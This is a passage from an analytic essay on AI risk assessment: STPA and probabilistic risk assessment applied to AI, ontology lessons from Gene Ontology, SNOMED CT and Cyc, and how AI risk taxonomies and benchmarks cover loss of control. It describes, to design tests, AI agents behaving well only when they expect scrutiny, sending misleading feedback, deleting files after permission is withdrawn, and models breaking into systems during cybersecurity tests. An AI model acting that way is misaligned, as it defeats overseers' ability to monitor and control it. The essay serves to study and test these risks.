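None of these studies gave independent STPA teams the same system and counted the hazards they shared. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) describes such a test but leaves it for later work. It also identifies a likely source of disagreement, which is that analysts with different perspectives draw different control structures. If one analyst includes the train driver as someone who can override the door controller and another doesn't, only the first will consider what happens when the driver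 gives the wrong command.

The later steps leave room for judgement too. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) reports that STPA was useful for refining the design of cars that coordinate with each other, but that completeness still depended on the participants' expertise and imagination.

An analysis can still be useful if another team would have produced a different one. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. Finding the defects they identified earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This judgement was made in hindsight, but it concerns preventing incidents, which matters more than how many hazards an analysis lists.

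### STPA for loss of control

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply the method to AI systems that people can no longer control. They model a human controller who oversees a system containing an AI. The controller can change the AI's instructions, update it or shut it down, and receives feedback about its behaviour. For the last step of STPA, they provide a table of AI-specific causes that analysts can use as prompts, such as an organisation depending on the AI too much to turn it off, or the AI sending misleading feedback.

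In the worked example, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to flag bomb threats in private chats. The four prompts lead to four mistakes the human controllers could make: leaving a failing agent in operation, updating it unnecessarily, removing it too late, or putting it back into service while it is still unsafe. One possible cause is that the agent can predict which of its decisions people will check and behaves well only on those.

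An evaluator could turn that cause into a propensity test by giving the agent enough information to predict which chats people will check, then secretly grading all of its decisions. If the agent misses 2% of the threats in the chats it expects people to check and 10% in the others, the eight-point gap is evidence that it behaves differently when it expects scrutiny, provided the two sets of chats are equally difficult. The example also suggests tests of the people and procedures around the model, such as measuring how long staff take to remove a failing agent.

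The four prompts can also produce tests for the earlier agent that has to free disk space. For example, the operator could withdraw permission to delete files halfway through the run, and the tester could count how many files the agent deletes afterward. A suite that checks only whether the backups survive wouldn't measure this.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues filled in the table and worked through the example themselves, and report no test in which others repeated the analysis. Their entries aren't entirely consistent. The text gives the hazard as an "unidentified bombing threat", but the hazard column of the accompanying table contains entries such as "Constraint on executing the right control action". The general table also contains the label "Control action interrupted", which isn't among the six subtypes they define for that column. Software that accepted only the defined subtypes would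 have rejected this label, but it couldn't have determined which subtype was right.

Language models can now carry out STPA. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) repeated analyses of three hardware systems with models from four companies. In 11 of the 12 combinations of company and system, the number of unsafe control actions found varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of at most 12% of the mean. But similar counts don't show that the runs found the same actions. Gemini 2.5 Flash reproduced its results exactly, so repeating its analysis would never reveal anything it had missed.

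In an analysis of the tool itself, each of the 15 hazards had at least one unsafe action linked to it. The program generates a slot for each type of unsafe action and builds the links as part of the procedure, so this result shows that the list is internally complete but is little evidence of whether any hazards are missing from it.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Engineers in nuclear power and spaceflight use probabilistic risk assessment to trace how accidents could unfold and estimate how likely and severe they would be. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adds a taxonomy covering four aspects of an AI system: its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its affordances, and the parts of the world it could harm. Assessors go through these aspects and write scenarios that lead from a property of the system to a harm.

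Two of their techniques are easy to turn into tests. In bottleneck analysis, the assessor imagines one aspect at its highest plausible level while the others stay fixed. For the disk-space agent, a tester could keep the same model and instructions but give it access to more folders, then see whether a new kind of failure appears. The other technique separates harm caused by competence from harm caused by incompetence. An agent might delete the backups because it recognises them and chooses the fastest solution, or because it mistakes them for old logs. Running the scene with and without a note clearly identifying the folder can help a tester distinguish these cases.

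To estimate the probability of a scenario, assessors break it into steps:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

They then place the result in one of nine likelihood bands and choose one of six severity levels. If two assessors agree on the first and last terms but one estimates the probability of misuse at 0.1% and the other at 10%, their final answers differ by a factor of 100. The method makes the source of that disagreement easy to find, and testing how often people can bypass the model's safeguards might help settle part of it.

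Teams discuss large differences and then take the highest remaining estimate, so that they don't understate the risk. This makes estimates from teams of different sizes harder to compare, since a system could appear more dangerous just because more people assessed it. Suppose each assessor is equally likely to choose level 3, 4 or 5, and discussion changes nobody's mind. One assessor's estimate will average 4, but the highest of four estimates will average about 4.8.

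Assessors may also put the same hazard in different categories. PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* lists "Programmatic Tool Use" as a capability, but "Tool Accessibility" and "Access Control" as affordances. An agent that deletes backups with a tool it shouldn't have could fit under any of the three. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately allow this overlap because real risks cross boundaries. The overlap is sensible for finding hazards, but it makes coverage by category hard to compare unless assessors follow a common rule for classifying them.

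The framework's developers have put the method into a spreadsheet, which was still an early test version in 2025. They say its standard format could support future studies of how consistent assessors are, but acknowledge that estimates for unprecedented events may not be fully reproducible. Experts who reviewed the framework asked for calibration exercises for assessors to complete before they start.

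### Would more teams help?

Structured methods can still be defensible when teams' hazard lists overlap very little. If each team finds a different part of the problem, the answer may be to use several teams and combine their lists.

A formula that ecologists use to estimate animal populations gives a rough idea of how many teams that would take. If the two hospital teams searched independently, and every failure was equally easy to find, the total number of failures would be about

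50 × 50 ÷ 17 ≈ 147

Each team would then have found about 34% of the total. Together, *k* such teams would find a share of 1 − 0.66*ᵏ*, which is 56% for two teams, 71% for three and 87% for five.

These assumptions probably don't hold. Some failures are much easier to think of than others, which makes the lists overlap more and the estimated total too low. Neither team listed omitted doses, and three more teams with similar training might have missed them too.

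The best direct evidence for combining analyses comes from a different method. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode compared participants' lists of risks with an expert analysis. Individual lists matched it poorly, but the combined lists matched it significantly better. Experts also judged that some of the risks counted as false alarms, because they were missing from the expert analysis, might be real. Two of the researchers had written the expert analysis, though other experts reviewed it.

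Teams with different experience seem more likely to catch hazards that the others miss. *Risk assessment of failure during transitioning from in-centre to home haemodialysis* describes an FMEA by two hospitals, one in Singapore that was planning a home dialysis programme and one in London that had run such a programme for decades. The teams worked separately and then adjusted the analysis together. AI developers could do the same with one group that builds agents and another that investigates security incidents.

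The drawback is the time this takes. A hospital FMEA typically occupies eight people for eight meetings of an hour and a half, or 96 hours of staff time, so five teams would need 480 hours. In a six-month trial described in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, hospital staff proposed 19 topics for FMEA but completed only eight. They dropped seven because participants lacked time. SecureBio had less than three weeks to test GPT-6.2 Astra.

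Incident records take less work to add. The hospital teams could have found omitted doses by searching their trust's database. AI evaluators can likewise add failures that developers have disclosed, such as the Claude models' attacks on real systems.

Combining lists also requires matching entries that describe the same hazard, and a formal description could save some of that work. Five teams with 50 entries each produce ten pairs of lists, with 2,500 possible matches per pair and 25,000 in all. If every entry records the step of the process it concerns, software can compare only entries for the same step. With five steps and ten entries per team for each, 5,000 possible matches remain for people to judge. The hospital teams agreed on the five main steps, which suggests that teams could at least sort most entries in the same way.

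## Gene Ontology, SNOMED CT and Cyc

Two teams can merge their hazard lists in a few meetings, but keeping a shared vocabulary usable for decades is harder, while many people apply it and the subject changes. Three large projects have run long enough to give some idea of what happens: Gene Ontology, which describes what genes do; SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for medical records; and Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense.

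### How a gene gets its annotation

In the 1990s most major biological databases had their own flat list of terms for what genes do. Around 1998 the teams behind three of them, for fruit flies, mice and yeast, set up Gene Ontology (GO), as Pitarch, Chagoyen and colleagues recount in *A review on Gene Ontology evaluations* (2025). GO describes a gene's product, usually a protein, in three ways: what it does at the molecular level, where in the cell it does it, and which larger process it serves. By July 2025 GO had 39,906 terms, with relations such as "is a", "part of" and "regulates". An annotation links a gene *g* to a term *t*, and it also holds for any more general term *u*:

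annotated(*g*, *t*) ∧ isA(*t*, *u*) → annotated(*g*, *u*)

A gene with the term "protein tyrosine kinase" therefore also counts as a "protein kinase".

Camon, Barrell and colleagues (2005), in *An evaluation of GO annotation retrieval for BioCreAtIvE and GOA*, describe how curators at the European Bioinformatics Institute make an annotation:

1. They choose a protein, such as one that matters in a disease.
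2. They look for papers that report experiments on it, and check which species the experiments used.
3. They read a whole paper and mark phrases that correspond to GO terms.
4. They read each term's definition before using it, and ask GO's editors for a new term if none fits.
5. They record the protein, the term, the paper and an evidence code.

The evidence code shows what kind of evidence supports an annotation. For example, curators annotated the human protein estrogen receptor beta with the term "estrogen receptor activity" based on a paper. They then copied the annotation to the mouse version of the protein with the code ISS, for sequence similarity, and named the human protein as the source. Another code, ND, means that a curator searched thoroughly and found no data, which distinguishes the gene from one that nobody has looked at.

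AI evaluators could use a code like ISS to mark a safety rating that is based partly on a comparison with another model, as Anthropic's rating of Claude Opus 5 was. They could use one like ND to mark an ability that testers looked for and didn't find.

Camon and colleagues found that curators chose the same term 39% of the time, a different term from the same branch 19% of the time and a term from a different branch 43% of the time. But they also estimated that 91% to 100% of the annotations were correct, so many of the differences were probably about which facts to record.

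The work is slow. Three curators took a month to annotate proteins from about 200 papers. If they worked on nothing else that month, the 185,000 papers behind GO's experimental annotations would take about 230 person-years at the same pace. The databases and other groups in the GO Consortium supply the curators, and anyone can use the results for free. Language models might reduce the work. But *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that in one trial they wrote some plausible definitions with subtle errors that only the more expert curators noticed. The consortium is now evaluating an AI agent that works with validation software.

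GO is very widely used. Pitarch and colleagues count annotations for 1.5 million gene products in more than 5,000 species, and over 159,000 citations. Major databases such as UniProt display its terms. People also use GO in ways its founders didn't plan for. Aleksander and colleagues revised the terms for how microbes attack their hosts, partly so that people can use them to meet US requirements on screening genetic sequences for dangerous functions.

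GO's developers at first put practical use ahead of logical rigor, and early critics found many logical faults. For instance, the branch for molecular activities included "structural molecule", which is a thing, not an activity. The developers fixed many of these faults later, when GO already had users who cared about the result.

### What revisions do to old results

Most biologists use GO for enrichment analysis. A study might compare infected and healthy people and find several hundred genes whose activity differs. Researchers then check whether any GO term applies to more of these genes than expected by chance.

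Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology*, repeated such analyses with GO versions from 2004 to 2015. One of their lists contained 967 genes linked to influenza. Biologists have known since 1981 that the body responds to influenza by producing interferon-gamma, so the term "response to interferon-gamma" ought to stand out. But GO had no such term until March 2008, and until 2011 only 15 genes carried it, two of them on the influenza list. If humans have about 20,000 genes, a random list of the same length would contain

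15 × 967 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 0.7

of those genes on average, and two or more of them about 16% of the time. Finding two was therefore no evidence of anything. By 2012 curators had given the term to 87 genes, and the same influenza data produced a significant result.

Across 104 disease analyses, Tomczak and colleagues measured how far the significant terms from two versions overlapped:

overlap = terms in both results ÷ terms in either result

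Combining the 2004 ontology with the 2015 annotations gave a median overlap of 0.27 with the latest results, while combining the 2015 ontology with annotations from before 2010 gave at most 0.1. The annotations affected the results more than the ontology's terms and relations did. An AI developer who keeps the same hazard categories but sorts many more tests into them could likewise reach different conclusions.

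Jacobson, Sedeño-Cortés and Pavlidis (2018), in *Monitoring changes in the Gene Ontology*, compared the results for 2,573 published gene lists at about the time of publication with those from January 2018. They counted a list as stable if its old and new results were more similar than those of 95% of pairs of unrelated lists. About 53% of the lists passed, including 71% of those up to ten years old and 38% of those 12 to 16 years old. This threshold was low, since an overlap of around 0.01 could be enough to pass.

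An earlier study by Groß and colleagues found that results were much more stable when it counted closely related terms as matches, though it used only two gene lists. A changed result can also be an improvement, as it was for influenza.

Annotations also follow researchers' interests. In 2015, 16% of human protein-coding genes had 58% of the annotations that Tomczak and colleagues counted, while about a third of the genes had none. Similarly, a hazard category may have hundreds of AI tests simply because it is easy to test.

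GO's editors are still making large changes. Between November 2022 and July 2025, they added 768 terms and removed 4,173, about a tenth of the total, often because a term was redundant or imprecise. To remove one group of terms about histones, the proteins that DNA wraps around, curators had to review more than 2,000 annotations by hand.

To handle this, the consortium dates and archives every release, marks removed terms as obsolete, points to a replacement where one exists, and asks researchers to cite the release they used. IEEE's original robot ontology, by comparison, went inactive after a decade without a completed revision. AI developers could easily adopt GO's versioning rule if they kept full records of their test runs, because someone could then sort the old runs under the new categories and see which conclusions changed.

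### Coding the same patient

SNOMED CT gives codes to diseases, symptoms, procedures and other things that clinicians record. It arranges them in hierarchies and adds relations between them. For example, it classifies pneumonia as a lung disease and lists the lung as its site. Health authorities, including the NHS in England, require its use in electronic records.

Even so, SNOMED CT is used unevenly. *Coding Systems for Clinical Decision Support* found that SNOMED CT could express most of the diagnoses in a test set. But in a working database that supports clinical decisions, only 89 of 790 diagnosis concepts had SNOMED CT codes.

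Clinicians and professional coders also disagree about which code to use. In 2006 Chiang and colleagues asked three physicians to code the same material independently. All three agreed on 44% of it with one browsing program and 53% with another. In 2007 Andrews and colleagues compared three professional coding companies, which chose the same concepts 33% of the time. *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT* reports both results and compares two people's codes for clinical text with a reference standard. All three sets of codes matched completely for 21.6% of the passages.

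Raw agreement can be much higher on an easier question. Vikström, Skånér and colleagues (2007), in *Mapping the categories of the Swedish primary health care version of ICD-10*, had two coders match categories from a standard classification of diseases to SNOMED CT and judge how close each match was. They agreed on 89% of these judgements, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.49. Working backwards from those figures, chance alone would have produced agreement of

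(0.89 − 0.49) ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 78%

A detailed ontology can be hard to use. *On the Annotation of Health Care Pathways* reports that SNOMED CT has 2,539 terms related to diabetes but no explicit diagnostic criteria for its terms. *Coding of procedures documented by general practitioners in Swedish primary care* found that SNOMED CT covered far more of the doctors' procedures than a simpler Swedish system, but that coding in such detail was difficult and slow, and the differences between similar concepts could be hard to understand. An ontology of AI hazards would face the same trade-off, since finer categories can describe more incidents but give testers more ways to disagree.

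Better software can increase agreement between coders. In the study by Chiang and colleagues, the choice of browser changed agreement by nine percentage points. Varghese, Sandmann and Dugas (2018), in *Web-Based Information Infrastructure Increases the Interrater Reliability of Medical Coders*, found that six medical experts agreed more when a system suggested codes, though they used a larger collection of vocabularies than SNOMED CT alone. Evaluators who measure agreement should therefore measure it with the software that testers will use.

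A code that differs from the reference can still be acceptable. *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding* found that software matched the reference codes for hospital diagnoses less often than human coders did, yet a panel of clinicians accepted about 90% of the software's choices. Both the software and the human coders did worse when a description combined several findings. Reports of AI incidents may cause the same difficulty, since one incident can involve several hazards.

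### The same term in several ontologies

Even when developers build good ontologies, they may not use each other's. Kamdar, Tudorache and Musen (2016), in *A Systematic Analysis of Term Reuse and Term Overlap across Biomedical Ontologies*, examined 377 ontologies with 5.7 million terms. They counted two terms as overlapping if their names or synonyms were nearly the same, and as reused if the ontologies shared an identifier or had an explicit link. For either measure, they calculated

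share = (terms in matching groups − number of groups) ÷ all terms

If "heart muscle" appears in four ontologies, for example, three of the four entries count as overlap. By this measure, 25% to 31% of terms overlapped, but less than 9% were reused. The Gene Ontology was an exception, as 74 other ontologies used its identifiers.

Some developers had tried to reuse terms and failed. The Basic Formal Ontology, an upper ontology, had 39 terms, but Kamdar and colleagues found 101 identifiers for them, because people had copied old versions or used the wrong web address. A program treats different identifiers as different things unless someone links them. After excluding successful and failed reuse, Kamdar and colleagues still found an overlap of about 13% to 17%.

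These figures probably overstate the duplication. A zebrafish's spleen and a frog's spleen have the same name but are different organs. The software also ignored common words such as "was", so it matched "WAS gene", a particular gene, with "gene".

AI developers who each publish an ontology could easily repeat this pattern. Two companies might both list "deception" with no machine-readable way to tell whether they mean the same thing. It would help if a single organisation issued the identifiers and developers' software looked them up automatically.

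### Cyc and common sense

The computer scientist Doug Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to fix what AI researchers called brittleness. Programs of the time could perform well in a narrow area and fail absurdly just outside it. A medical program might recommend a pregnancy test for a man because nobody had written a rule against it. Lenat wanted to give computers the background knowledge that people take for granted, such as the fact that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table (Lenat, 1995).

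*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) explains that staff found such facts by taking ordinary sentences and asking what a reader had to know to understand them. In a sentence about someone leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", "its" must refer to the horse, but if "head" were replaced with "roof", it would have to refer to the barn. Staff then wrote rules such as "animals have heads" in a formal language, as generally as they could. A single rule about the biological classification of species replaced about 100 million statements, such as that a moose isn't a mouse. Most rules hold only by default, and some only in a stated context.

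Cyc's language can express nearly anything that people say, but reasoning in it is very slow. Cyc therefore relies on more than 1,100 specialised programs, each of which handles one kind of problem quickly. It also had a general theorem-proving program as a last resort, but the team switched it off in about 2013 after it ran out of time on over a million queries in a row. The same trade-off applied to the robot ontology CORA, and its developers distributed a simpler version with fewer rules.

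Cyc had some commercial uses. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), it inferred from an organisational chart that two people knew each other because they had once sat next to each other, and flagged a possible case of insider dealing. But for each new customer, staff had to interview experts and add what they learned to Cyc. If Cyc was still too slow, they asked the experts what shortcuts they took and often wrote another specialised program. Cyc might not make an absurd mistake in a new area, but it needed a lot of manual work before it was useful there.

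In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, probably twice that. His labour estimate was about right, but his estimate of the rules was far too low. By 2025 Cyc had taken $200 million and 2,000 person-years and held about 30 million assertions, according to Yuxi Liu's essay, quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025). Assertions were fairly cheap, at less than $7 each, but nobody knew how many would be enough. Lenat had predicted that Cyc would eventually learn for itself by reading, but Liu concludes that this breakthrough never came.

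Liu, in *Cyc*, also blames the secrecy of Lenat's company, Cycorp, and finds no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) is more sympathetic to the goal, but agrees that Cyc's being closed may have hurt its reception. Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally got less done overall, partly because their work was less coherent.

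Cyc's defenders reply that it can give a complete chain of reasoning with a source for every step, which language models can't do reliably. Lenat and Marcus propose combining the two so that each can check the other. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus argues that someone still has to achieve what Lenat was attempting, though he doesn't expect Cyc to replace language models.

Part of Lenat and Marcus's case is out of date. They cite a 2023 version of ChatGPT that said Romeo kills himself but then couldn't work out whether he dies in the play. Models like GPT-6 Astra, which spent 41 hours building and adapting a browser attack, are plainly more capable than that. The argument for traceable reasoning has held up better, because a developer who decides that a model is safe to release should be able to show which test supports each step of the reasoning.

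### A narrow purpose and users who gain at once

The histories suggest a few conditions for success, though these are inferred from three cases and haven't been tested. GO had the narrow purpose of describing what gene products do. Its editors could tell when a term was out of scope, and over time they removed thousands. Cyc was meant to cover everything people take for granted, so its staff had no natural place to stop.

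GO was also useful to its users immediately, since a biologist with a list of 900 genes could run an enrichment analysis the same day. With SNOMED CT, busy doctors do the coding, but much of the benefit goes to people who later exchange or analyse the records. Cyc's customers had to wait for its staff to write down more knowledge.

Paid curators seem necessary but aren't enough. Cyc had full-time staff for decades, and the professional coding companies agreed on only a third of concepts. GO's versioning rule didn't keep results stable, but it let Tomczak and colleagues rerun old analyses and see how much the results changed.

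GO may also have succeeded for reasons that AI evaluators can't copy. Biologists can identify a gene by its sequence, so they can usually tell whether two databases describe the same one, but evaluators have no sequence to compare for an ability such as "stealth". Curators of public databases also had reasons to share their annotations, whereas AI companies compete and keep many of their tests secret.

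The closest equivalent for AI would be a small ontology for recording what an agent did in a test run, under which conditions and on what evidence. Developers could use it immediately, for instance to find environments whose isolation hasn't been checked recently. Someone would have to pay staff to maintain it. SNOMED CT's record is also a reason to test whether different people apply the terms the same way before adding thousands more.

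## AI risk lists, and what happens when benchmarks are mapped to one

AI evaluators have no equivalent of the Gene Ontology, but they have dozens of lists of AI risks. If developers sorted their tests under the same list, readers could see which risks had few tests or none. In 2025, researchers sorted nearly 200,000 benchmark questions this way. They found some large gaps, but their own sorting rules produced some of their most striking figures.

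### Three lists for three purposes

MLCommons, an industry consortium, released AILuminate in December 2024 to grade chatbot safety. It covers 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, hate, privacy and indiscriminate weapons. Testers send a chatbot a large set of prompts from these categories and score it on how often its answers break the rules. MLCommons designed the list and the test together, so every category has prompts.

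The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks from other people's lists. Its first version, in August 2024, had about 770 risks from 43 documents, and the latest has 1,725 from 74. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) classifies the risks in two ways. A Causal Taxonomy records whether a human or an AI causes the risk, whether they do so intentionally, and whether it happens before or after deployment. A Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by type of harm into seven domains, such as misinformation, and 24 subdomains.

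The source documents covered eight of the 24 subdomains on average, with a range of one to 20. Only 7% included risks from AI systems interacting, and only 3% included the welfare of AI systems. Some documents are narrow on purpose, and almost any list will look incomplete beside one pooled from 74 documents, so low coverage doesn't necessarily mean a document is bad.

The EU's Code of Practice is meant to help developers decide what to assess. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. They must also look for other risks that meet the AI Act's criteria. During the negotiations, people disagreed about whether to focus on extreme risks or give equal weight to others, such as risks to fundamental rights. The four risks mostly reflect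 traditional AI safety concerns, according to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025).

The Code lists capabilities, propensities and affordances as possible sources of these risks, but doesn't specify which sources lead to which risk. A developer could test all 14 capabilities and still have to decide which results matter for loss of control.

| | AILuminate | MIT Repository | EU Code |
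|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Grade chatbots | Collect and sort published risks | Decide what developers must assess |
| Structure | 12 hazards | 24 subdomains in 7 domains, plus a causal classification | 4 named risks; 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, 13 affordances and other sources |
| Comes with tests | Yes | No | No |
| Loss of control | No category | Spread over several subdomains | One of the four named risks |

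People already use the MIT subdomains as a checklist. For example, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) compares them with the risks that OpenAI's safety policy prioritises for evaluation. But the subdomains are too broad to organise a dangerous capability suite. One combines cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Another, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", includes deception, persuasion, cyber offence, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. A developer could have hundreds of tests of biology, hacking, stealth and AI research and still cover only those two subdomains, or 8% of the list, while a developer with one easy question per subdomain would cover 100%.

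It is also unclear whether different people would sort risks the same way, because Slattery and colleagues haven't tested this with outsiders. A single reviewer classified each risk, discussing it with the team where necessary. The subdomains overlap, so the reviewer had to choose the most relevant one. AI-generated disinformation, for example, fits under both "misinformation" and "malicious actors".

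### One harm in three lists

Loss of control is a good test of whether these lists can be used together. The Code describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. AILuminate has no category for it, which makes sense for a benchmark that grades a chatbot's answers.

Slattery and colleagues mention loss of control as an example of the harms their taxonomy covers, but none of the 24 subdomains has that name. The closest are "AI pursuing its own goals", the subdomain for dangerous capabilities, and "loss of human agency and autonomy", which includes people delegating key decisions to AI.

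The repository's sources also divide the subject differently. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists nine new documents. One separates sudden from gradual loss of control, while another treats loss of control as one of four main types of risk. A coder could reasonably put the sudden and gradual kinds in different domains. Anyone counting all the entries about loss of control would therefore have to search several subdomains and read the entries.

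Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the evaluation company Apollo Research, reviewed definitions of loss of control and found no consensus that policymakers could use. Some definitions require an AI more intelligent than humans, while others require only a sufficiently capable machine. Some refer to control and others to oversight, and they differ on whether people must be unable to regain control.

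The differences matter for real cases. Whether the Claude models' break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests count as loss of control depends on the definition:

| Source of the definition | What it requires | Was this loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| US bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal | Any of several behaviours, such as operating beyond the intended scope | Yes |
| EU Code | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | Arguable |
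| Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities | AI operates outside human control, with no clear path to regaining it | No |

The models did something their testers hadn't intended, but nothing indicates that Anthropic was unable to shut them down. Regulators who agree on all the facts of the incident could still disagree about whether it meets the Code's definition.

Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control, based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They based these categories on 12 scenarios from the literature, using economic impact as a proxy for severity and persistence. They don't regard the boundaries as exact.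 The Anthropic incidents would probably be deviations.

These degrees are more useful for sorting incidents than tests. Suppose that, during a test, the disk-space agent keeps deleting files after the operator withdraws permission. This causes no harm in the test, but the same behaviour could be trivial on one server and disastrous in a power grid. Stix and colleagues recognise that the setting matters, and their practical advice concerns where a system runs and what it can do there.

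They also distinguish affordances from permissions, which helps in designing tests. To test whether the disk-space agent respects an instruction to leave the backups alone, the operator has to deny it permission to delete them but leave it the affordance, meaning it is still able to delete them.

### Risk lists that software can read

Two projects have turned risk vocabularies into something closer to an ontology. Golpayegani, in *AIRO*, defines classes for AI systems, the people they affect, and the steps from a hazard to a harm:

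hazard → risk → consequence → impact → person or group affected

AIRO also has relations for controls, which can detect, mitigate or eliminate an event. For the disk-space agent, a user could enter the deletion of the only backups as a hazard, the permanent loss of the database as a risk, and write protection as a control. Software could then search hundreds of such records for hazards with no control.

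AIRO has no class for a task, a test environment or an evaluation. It also defines a capability as something that enables a system to achieve its purposes. This definition suits a product with a stated use, but dangerous capability evaluations often test for abilities unrelated to a product's purpose, such as a general assistant's ability to break into a browser.

IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus* comes closer to what evaluators need. Its classes include risks, tasks, benchmarks, evaluations and results, and one extension connects risks to evaluations. IBM defines a capability separately from the system's purpose and from the tasks it performs in a particular deployment. Both a risk *r* and a task *t* can require a capability *c*, so an evaluator could add a rule to find tests for each risk:

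requires(*r*, *c*) ∧ requires(*t*, *c*) → relevant(*t*, *r*)

If a cyberattack and a benchmark task both require writing exploits, the rule marks the task as relevant to the attack. How selective the rule is depends on the capabilities people enter. If someone had entered "writes code" as a requirement for the attack, the rule would also mark every programming exercise as relevant.

AI Atlas Nexus also lets users mark a term in one list as an exact, close, related, broader or narrower match for a term in another. They could mark "evading human oversight" as narrower than "loss of control", for instance, so that a program wouldn't treat the terms as equivalent. IBM also reuses some of AIRO's identifiers, whereas many developers of biomedical ontologies failed to reuse each other's. But AI Atlas Nexus has no class for a test environment, an affordance or elicitation, so users couldn't use it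 to explain why two laboratories got different results on the same task.

No dangerous capability suite appears to use AIRO or AI Atlas Nexus as its structure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind organise their suites around their own thresholds. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page describes work on incidents, laws and ways to reduce risks, but no project that sorts evaluations.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) examines whether risk frameworks lead to tests that someone has run. It notes that the MIT Repository isn't meant to show how to measure the risks it lists. It describes AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark built on a taxonomy of regulations and company policies, as an unusual step towards measurement.

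### Labelling 194,955 questions

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, wanted to know how well existing benchmarks cover the EU Code. They proceeded as follows:

1. They reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to find commonly used benchmarks.
2. They chose six benchmarks with 194,955 questions in total.
3. Five experts labelled a sample of 597 questions with the capabilities and propensities that each one tests. A question could have several labels or none.
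4. Three language models labelled the same sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed best with the experts, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.
5. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled all the questions.
6. The team decided which labels count towards each of the Code's four named risks and added them up.

The mapping used 13 capabilities and nine propensities, one fewer of each than the Code's final lists contain. It left out affordances, which depend on where a model runs and not on how a question is worded.

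The questions were spread very unevenly across capabilities and propensities. More than 104,000 had the label for a tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact), and 56,249 had the label for discriminatory bias. Only 31 tested offensive cyber capabilities, 17 tested CBRN capabilities and five tested autonomy. No questions tested three of the capabilities (evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and AI research) or two of the propensities (colluding with other AI systems and coming into conflict with them).

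The six benchmarks have at least one question for 17 of the 22 categories (77%). Prandi and colleagues instead emphasise each category's share of the questions, which makes coverage of most dangerous capabilities look close to zero. Neither figure is enough to judge a suite. Five questions on autonomy can't establish much, but a test with a small share of the questions isn't necessarily weak. OpenAI's debugging test has 41 tasks, which would be 0.02% of this collection, yet OpenAI uses it to judge how close a model is to a danger threshold.

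The total also includes many questions that developers don't normally use for testing. Prandi and colleagues count 115,700 questions in MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional knowledge. That is exactly the sum of the 14,042 test questions, 1,816 development and validation questions, and 99,842 auxiliary training questions from other sources in MMLU's public download. About half of the whole collection therefore seems to be training material, which makes the raw counts a poor guide to what companies measure.

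### What the zeros mean

Five of the six benchmarks test general knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness or social bias. The sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, consists of very hard questions written by experts. None was designed to test dangerous capabilities and, unsurprisingly, none requires a model to escape oversight or copy itself.

The choice of benchmarks made such gaps more likely. Prandi and colleagues' survey of developers' documents found that OpenAI and Anthropic both used a biology test from SecureBio, but they left it out of their final six benchmarks without giving a specific reason. They included Humanity's Last Exam, although none of the documents mentioned it. They excluded programming benchmarks because they saw little direct relevance to safety, yet their instructions to the labelling model give writing Python code to analyse data as an example of tool use, one of the capabilities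 the Code lists. They found only 191 questions on tool use.

Dedicated tests for some of the missing capabilities already existed. OpenAI had published MLE-Bench and PaperBench, which test parts of AI research. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on proxy tasks for stealth, which is closely related to evading oversight. The claim that no standardised way to detect these abilities existed is therefore too strong, at least for AI research.

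Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also use specialised and often confidential evaluations, but argue that outsiders can't rely on these to check compliance because they aren't part of a standardised public system. This is a reasonable defence of the narrower claim that widely reported general benchmarks aren't enough to show compliance with the Code.

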